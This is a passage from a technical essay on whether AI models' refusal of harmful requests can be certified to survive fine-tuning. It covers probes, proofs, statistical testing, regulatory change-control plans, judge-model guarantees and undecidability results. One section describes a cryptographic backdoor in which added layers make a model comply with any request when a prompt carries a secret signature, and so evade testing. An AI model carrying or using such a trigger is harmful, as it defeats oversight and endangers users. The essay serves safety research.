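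Retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the model but encoded differently. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. In a test of 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them.

Larger updates can do less damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models and applied them to versions that developers had trained to chat or reason. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the change in the probes' AUC ranged from a loss of 0.015 to a gain of 0.053.

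Where a probe reads the model may explain part of the difference. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred well when they read the text's tokens, but only partly when they read the position where the model forms its answer. Duan read the last token of a prompt in chat format, whereas Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of a plain prompt. In a small follow-up of 12 cases, Duan saw AUC fall by 0.082 for probes on the model's answers, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompts. Barrier steering reads the answer's tokens, so it may be less stable than a method that reads the prompt.

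AUC also measures only how well a probe ranks examples, while a barrier needs its zero point to stay in the right place. At a fixed cut-off, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the versions trained to reason. A barrier with the same shift would interfere with many more harmless answers, and a shift the other way would let harmful ones through.

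Steering directions transfer only partly. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve a model's maths when added to its hidden states, then swapped them between closely related models. In five pairings, the swapped vectors gave between 28% and 74% of the gain that the recipient's own vectors gave. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* found that the refusal direction drifts throughout fine-tuning and moves most in the early stages, so even a short run may require a new check. Changing the training method may matter even more, since *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that the method affects how a model computes refusals.

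A developer who uses an activation barrier should therefore test it again after every fine-tuning run, and repair or retrain it if necessary.

### Proofs built from an explanation of the network

Some researchers try to explain how a network works and use the explanation to prove how well it performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for tiny transformers whose task is to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

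The networks had learned to pay more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and to copy the number that gets the most attention. The table shows how much computation this knowledge saves. The accuracies are averages over 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
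| Use more of the explanation | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. The argument still holds after every update, so the developer only has to run the program again, which for the second proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input. If training has changed the network's method, the program may return a lower bound that is correct but too low to be useful.

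Gross and colleagues trained the 151 networks separately from different random starting weights, so their results show that one argument can cover many networks that learned the same method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work on such proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. No one appears to have fine-tuned a certified network and then rerun its proof. Running the program on intervals instead of single weights is also untried, and could certify every set of weights within those intervals before training.

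The main obstacle is the size of the network. Every explanation leaves out parts of the network that look like noise, and the proof has to assume that these parts combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors build up quickly from one part to the next, even when the actual noise is small. Their networks had a single layer, and nobody has a comparably complete explanation of what makes a large chatbot refuse a request.

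### Testing every version

Testing doesn't require an explanation of how the network works. If a model passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gave 299 refusals for a 1% limit.

This confidence applies to one version. If a developer tests 20 versions this way and each has a true failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. To keep 95% confidence in all 20 results together, the developer can allow each test a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%. That takes about 6,000 tests per version, or 120,000 in total.

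The number of tests per version rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the permitted error, but the total can still become large. At one release every five hours, Cursor would produce 1,752 versions a year, with no planned end. One option is to allot version i a fraction 1/(i(i + 1)) of the 5%, since these fractions never add up to more than one. Version 1,752 would then need about 17,900 tests, and the whole year about 28 million.

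A rule that allows no failures can also reject models that meet the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass all 6,000 tests only about 5% of the time. The developer could permit a few failures, but would then need more tests for the same guarantee.

The prompts should also be new each time, in case the developer has trained the latest version on the ones that an earlier version failed.

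### Losing one point at a time

Developers often compare a new version with the one it replaces, and accept it if it is at most slightly worse. If each update may lower the refusal rate by one percentage point, a model that starts by refusing 99% of harmful requests could refuse only 79% after 20 updates, even though every update passed its test.

Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*. The term comes from drug trials, where researchers may approve a new drug because it is not much worse than an existing one, then use it as the standard for the next. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) studies the same problem in medical software. In its simulations, performance regularly deteriorated under simple approval rules that did not control the overall error rate. Two rules that did control it limited the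 deterioration and still approved most useful changes, in a setting where the patient population stayed the same.

Comparing every version with the original removes this source of decline. If no version may be more than one point worse than the original, the total permitted loss is one point, apart from statistical error. An absolute requirement, such as refusing at least 98% of harmful requests, has the same effect. The barrier filter for fine-tuning in the previous section allows the same decline if the developer resets its reference model at each update, because up to 5% of the listed answers may then get worse every time.

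### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal procedure for software that will change after approval. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022, and the agency finalised guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The plan has three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications.
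- A protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates.
- An assessment of their benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any other significant change still needs one.

The plan sets the tests and pass marks before anyone has seen the new version, which makes it harder to lower the standard afterwards. The law also addresses one route to bio-creep. Manufacturers often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has such a plan, only the version from before the planned changes can serve as the comparison.

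These rules regulate updates without requiring a proof about the weights. A chatbot developer could do the same for refusals by publishing the permitted changes, the tests and the fixed reference version in advance. The strength of the guarantee would depend on the tests, and on whether an update had effects that they didn't measure.

### Certifying the judge

Tests of refusals usually rely on a judge model, and judges make mistakes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives an upper limit on how often a fine-tuned judge is wrong about whether an answer is safe. This limit can be calculated without a separate test set.

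*PAC-Bayes* theory limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. In the version that Lamb and colleagues use, the limit depends on how briefly one can describe the change that fine-tuning made. There are few short descriptions, so none is likely to fit the training examples well by luck.

Lamb and colleagues therefore make the change extremely small. In one configuration for Llama-Guard-3-8B, a judge with about 8 billion weights, fine-tuning sets a single number in each of the 32 layers. Storing these numbers at two bits each takes 64 bits, but the usual format also stores a scale for every layer, which brings the total to 576 bits. They use one scale for all the layers, which reduces the total to 80 bits.

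Suppose such a judge makes errors on 10% of 10,000 training examples. With 95% confidence, the formula puts its error rate on new examples at no more than about 14% if the description takes 80 bits, and about 21% if it takes 576 bits. In tests with five judge models and four benchmarks, the single-scale method always gave the tightest limits. The size of the fine-tuning change mattered more than the size of the judge.

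The limit holds for all possible judges of this kind at once, so a developer can retrain the judge many times on the same examples and calculate a valid limit for each version, without new data or a correction for the number of versions. Each description must start from the same original model.

But the guarantee no longer applies after an update to the chatbot whose answers the judge evaluates. Lamb and colleagues require the chatbot's weights, system prompt and sampling method, as well as the distribution of user prompts, to stay the same. The developer needs a new sample of answers with reliable labels after each update. The limit also applies only to the average over the distribution of user prompts, so the judge could still be wrong about most answers of a rare kind.

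The same reasoning could in principle apply to the chatbot's own refusals. If every update were an 80-bit change to the same original model, about 58,500 random prompts would support a failure limit of 0.1% for every version that refused them all. The developer could reuse those prompts indefinitely, even for training. But ordinary LoRA fine-tuning may change ten million weights. At four bits per weight, the developer would need about 28 billion prompts for the same limit.

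## Do undecidability and hardness results rule such certificates out?

The certificates in earlier sections cover little of a language model because their bounds are too loose or the calculations too large. Better methods could reduce both problems. Some researchers cite classical theorems about computation to argue that no method could ever be good enough. These theorems are correct, but most concern a harder task than certifying one model.

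### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property, such as never outputting a bomb recipe. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as being under a million characters long.

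Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program refuses every request. To find out whether some program M ever stops, we could write a new program that runs M and then refuses whatever the user asked. If M stops, the new program refuses every request. If M runs forever, it never answers. Applying the algorithm to the new program would therefore tell us whether M stops, but Turing showed that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

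### From having a property to keeping it

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends this to systems that modify themselves. An update rule takes a program's code and produces its successor's code. The theorem is that, for a broad class of update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves the program's status as safe or unsafe.

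The proof treats "the update preserves this program's status" as a property in its own right, and applies Rice's theorem to it. This works under the following assumptions:

- Programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike.
- A program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

The silent program keeps its status and the program in the last assumption loses it, so some programs have the new property and others don't.

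In one example, a program is safe if it answers every question with an even number. The update adds 2 to every answer, except that it turns any program that answers 0 to question 0 into one that answers 1 to everything. All the assumptions hold, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status.

Yet a program that now answers 2 to every question will later answer 4, then 6, then 8, and its answers will always be even. The certificate is the invariant set of all programs whose answers are all even and whose answer to question 0 is at least 2.

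Gumbau Mezquita also draws two stronger conclusions, but neither follows from the theorem. The first is that even if a program is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next update. In the example, anyone who knows that the answers are all even can decide this by asking question 0. The second is that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing, but the program above changes its answers at every update.

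The first conclusion does hold for some update rules. Suppose a program is "safe" if it answers 0 to question 0, and the update makes it answer each question as it used to answer the next one. The updated program is then safe exactly when the original answered 0 to question 1, and no algorithm can determine that for every program.

### What a certificate doesn't have to do

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always decides correctly whether an arbitrary program is safe. A sound verifier may also return "unknown", as bound propagation often does in effect, and the theorem implies that such a verifier must fail to prove some safe programs safe. A developer needs a proof for only one model, though, and can change the model if the proof fails.

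Gumbau Mezquita also considers verifiers that look only at a program's answers to a finite list of inputs. If the list for each stage is fixed in advance, some sequence of programs passes every check while misbehaving on other inputs. Gumbau Mezquita then argues that any verifier that finishes must work this way, which is wrong, because a verifier can also read the program. If a program's only instruction is to print "no", a verifier that reads it can conclude that it prints "no" on every one of infinitely many inputs. Bound propagation likewise covers every point in a box with one calculation.

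Real networks are also finite. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that if a network always stops and its input has L bits, running it on all 2^L inputs settles any property that a program can check on each output. This is possible only in principle, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts.

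The same is true of training. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings, which is a huge but finite number. If there are also finitely many permitted batches and possible values for the training rule's other stored numbers, an algorithm could in principle find every setting that training can reach.

Gumbau Mezquita replies with Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure of every size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed structure can be checked, but argues that a self-modifying system might turn into any of them. This could matter for a system that adds memory or redesigns itself without limit. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the network's weights but not its size, so all the possible successors belong to one finite set.

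Agents are a harder case. Melo and colleagues warn that a program that repeatedly calls a language model until the model outputs a stop signal may never halt, even though each call does. Limiting the number of calls ensures that the program halts.

### Restricting the update

The persistence theorem applies only if at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. If the training rule moves the weights back into a certified region after every step, no such program exists, so the theorem doesn't apply.

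Gumbau Mezquita accepts this but replies that the restriction sacrifices some of the system's capacity to improve itself, so the system is no longer fully general. That is true if "general" means free to become any program, but a useful chatbot hardly needs that freedom. The practical drawback is that a certified region limits what the model can learn. Earlier experiments suggest that this loss can be large, but the theorem gives no estimate of it.

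Melo and colleagues agree that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can judge an arbitrary AI system, but they conclude that developers should start from components proved to have the property and combine them only through operations proved to preserve it. This produces infinitely many systems that need no further check. One of their examples is an output filter that replaces any answer a judge program rejects with an approved default. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty, and they haven't yet applied the approach to a language model.

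*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small working system of this kind, a program that can rewrite the rules of the interpreter that runs it. Each change must come with a proof, checked by Lean's kernel, that the new rules only extend the old ones, so the interpreter can keep gaining new behaviour without losing this guarantee. One accepted change let a number be applied as if it were a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while 1 + 2 is still 3. The kernel rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

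A drawback of this approach is that the kernel rejects any harmless change that nobody can find a proof for. There is also still no exact definition of "refuses harmful requests", as there is for "only extends the old rules".

### Hard problems about finite networks

Finiteness makes the problem decidable but does not settle how long a proof takes. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Großmann (2026) recounts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. This is consistent with the co-NP-completeness mentioned earlier, because NP-completeness applies to finding a counterexample and co-NP-completeness to showing that none exists.

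The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose x, y and z must each be 0 or 1, and one rule is that at least one of them is 1. Then ReLU(1 − x − y − z) is 0 if the rule holds and 1 if it doesn't. A network that adds up one such term per rule outputs 0 exactly when its input solves the puzzle. Further terms can penalise inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the output is always above 0 means proving that the puzzle has no solution, and no known algorithm can do that quickly for every puzzle.

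Most experts also believe that NP and co-NP are different. If they are, some true properties of networks have no short proof, so even a better search method couldn't find one.

These results concern the networks of each size that are hardest to verify. If a single pass of interval bounds proves a property of a particular network, the proof takes about as long as running the network a few times, and it remains valid despite any hardness theorem. Certified training makes such quick proofs more likely to succeed. Großmann, who doubts that general guarantees are possible, agrees that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

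Training for easy verification doesn't always succeed: alpha-beta-CROWN has timed out on networks trained this way. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model could be trained this way without losing much of its ability.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the stronger claim that verifying a system's safety is co-NP-complete even when some error is tolerated. Yao assumes that the system could represent any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, and that "safe" means no catastrophic output on any input. The result therefore doesn't rule out a statistical upper bound on the failure rate, which random tests with no failures can support however complicated the model is.

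Yao also argues that society will tolerate less error as systems become more powerful, and derives a limit of one in a billion. Supporting that limit would take about 3 billion tests without a failure for every version. This is a serious objection to relying on tests alone for the most dangerous behaviours.

### Transformers and very long inputs

The most extreme hardness result comes from Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. They study a simplified transformer in which each position takes information from exactly one other position instead of averaging over many. They ask whether any input makes the transformer output "yes", where "yes" could stand for a forbidden answer.

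They prove that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. This is because a small transformer can check a count up to 2^(2^N), where N grows with the transformer's size, so the shortest input that triggers a "yes" can be about that long, or roughly 10³⁰⁸ symbols for N = 10.

Nobody can send a chatbot a prompt of that length. If inputs are limited to 1,000 tokens, a counterexample can be checked quickly, and the problem is of the same kind as for ReLU networks, which is still hard but far easier than without the limit. Lack of research may be a more immediate obstacle. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that researchers have so far studied the verification of transformers "only sparingly".

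### Behaviour hidden by cryptography

Cryptography lets an attacker build hard puzzles into a real network on purpose, even if they rarely arise there by chance. Suppose an attacker adds layers to a model that check whether the prompt contains a valid digital signature and, if it does, make the model comply with any request. The attacker signs prompts with a secret key. Nobody without the key can feasibly find a prompt that triggers the behaviour, even with full access to the weights, so random tests will miss it.

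Großmann describes a related result by Ball and colleagues (2026), who construct language models for which no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

A sound verifier won't certify the attacker's model, because "refuses every harmful request" is false for it. But the verifier may also fail to certify a safe model. Suppose the added layers apply a cryptographic hash function to the prompt and comply only if the result equals a certain number, which no permitted prompt produces. The model is then safe, but proving it requires ruling out every permitted prompt, and there is no known shortcut for a good hash function. The verifier would probably answer "unknown" for both models.

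Cryptography therefore limits which safe models anyone can certify, but sound certificates remain reliable. A developer who insists on a proof would reject both models, which seems right for weights from an untrusted source. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce a signature check.

### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes a different difficulty, which arises when an AI system has to approve its own successors. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, using a set of proof rules T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that works the same way with the same rules. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it tries to prove in general that whenever T proves an action is safe, the action really is safe.

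Löb's theorem prevents this. For any proof rules strong enough for basic arithmetic, it states that

if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S

Let S be "pressing this button is safe". If T could prove the general statement, it could prove the case for S, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove S. It would also prove that every other action is safe, however disastrous. So an agent whose rules are trustworthy can't use them to approve an exact copy of itself on these grounds.

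The agent could approve a successor with weaker rules. A commenter on *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* writes that a new system can believe in the soundness of the old one but not in its own. In a long line of successors, though, each would be weaker than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work contains two constructions that avoid this decline. In both, every agent can justify the next, and none falls below a set level of proving power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens what the agent believes about its own beliefs until Löb's theorem no longer follows.

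This form of the obstacle doesn't apply to a certificate for fine-tuning. The verifier is separate from the model, and it proves a particular statement, such as "every setting of the weights in this box gives an acceptable answer to these prompts". The engineers must trust the verifier's rules, but the verifier never has to prove that its own rules are sound. An update changes the weights but not the rules. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on the obstacle, similarly suggests that assuming a "fixed meta level" might make an AI's properties easier to prove.

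Gumbau Mezquita raises the related worry that a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI too, and would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. A proof checker avoids this regress because it only checks each step of a proof that someone else supplies, and doesn't have to predict what the model will do. The supplier can be far more capable than the checker.

The obstacle could return if an AI system were allowed to replace the verifier and the old verifier had to approve the new one's proof rules. Amin's design lets the program change the standard for accepting changes, subject to a check one level up. Amin lists the theory of such repeated self-reference as an open question. A developer who only wants refusals to survive fine-tuning can keep the verifier fixed and let people decide whether to replace it.
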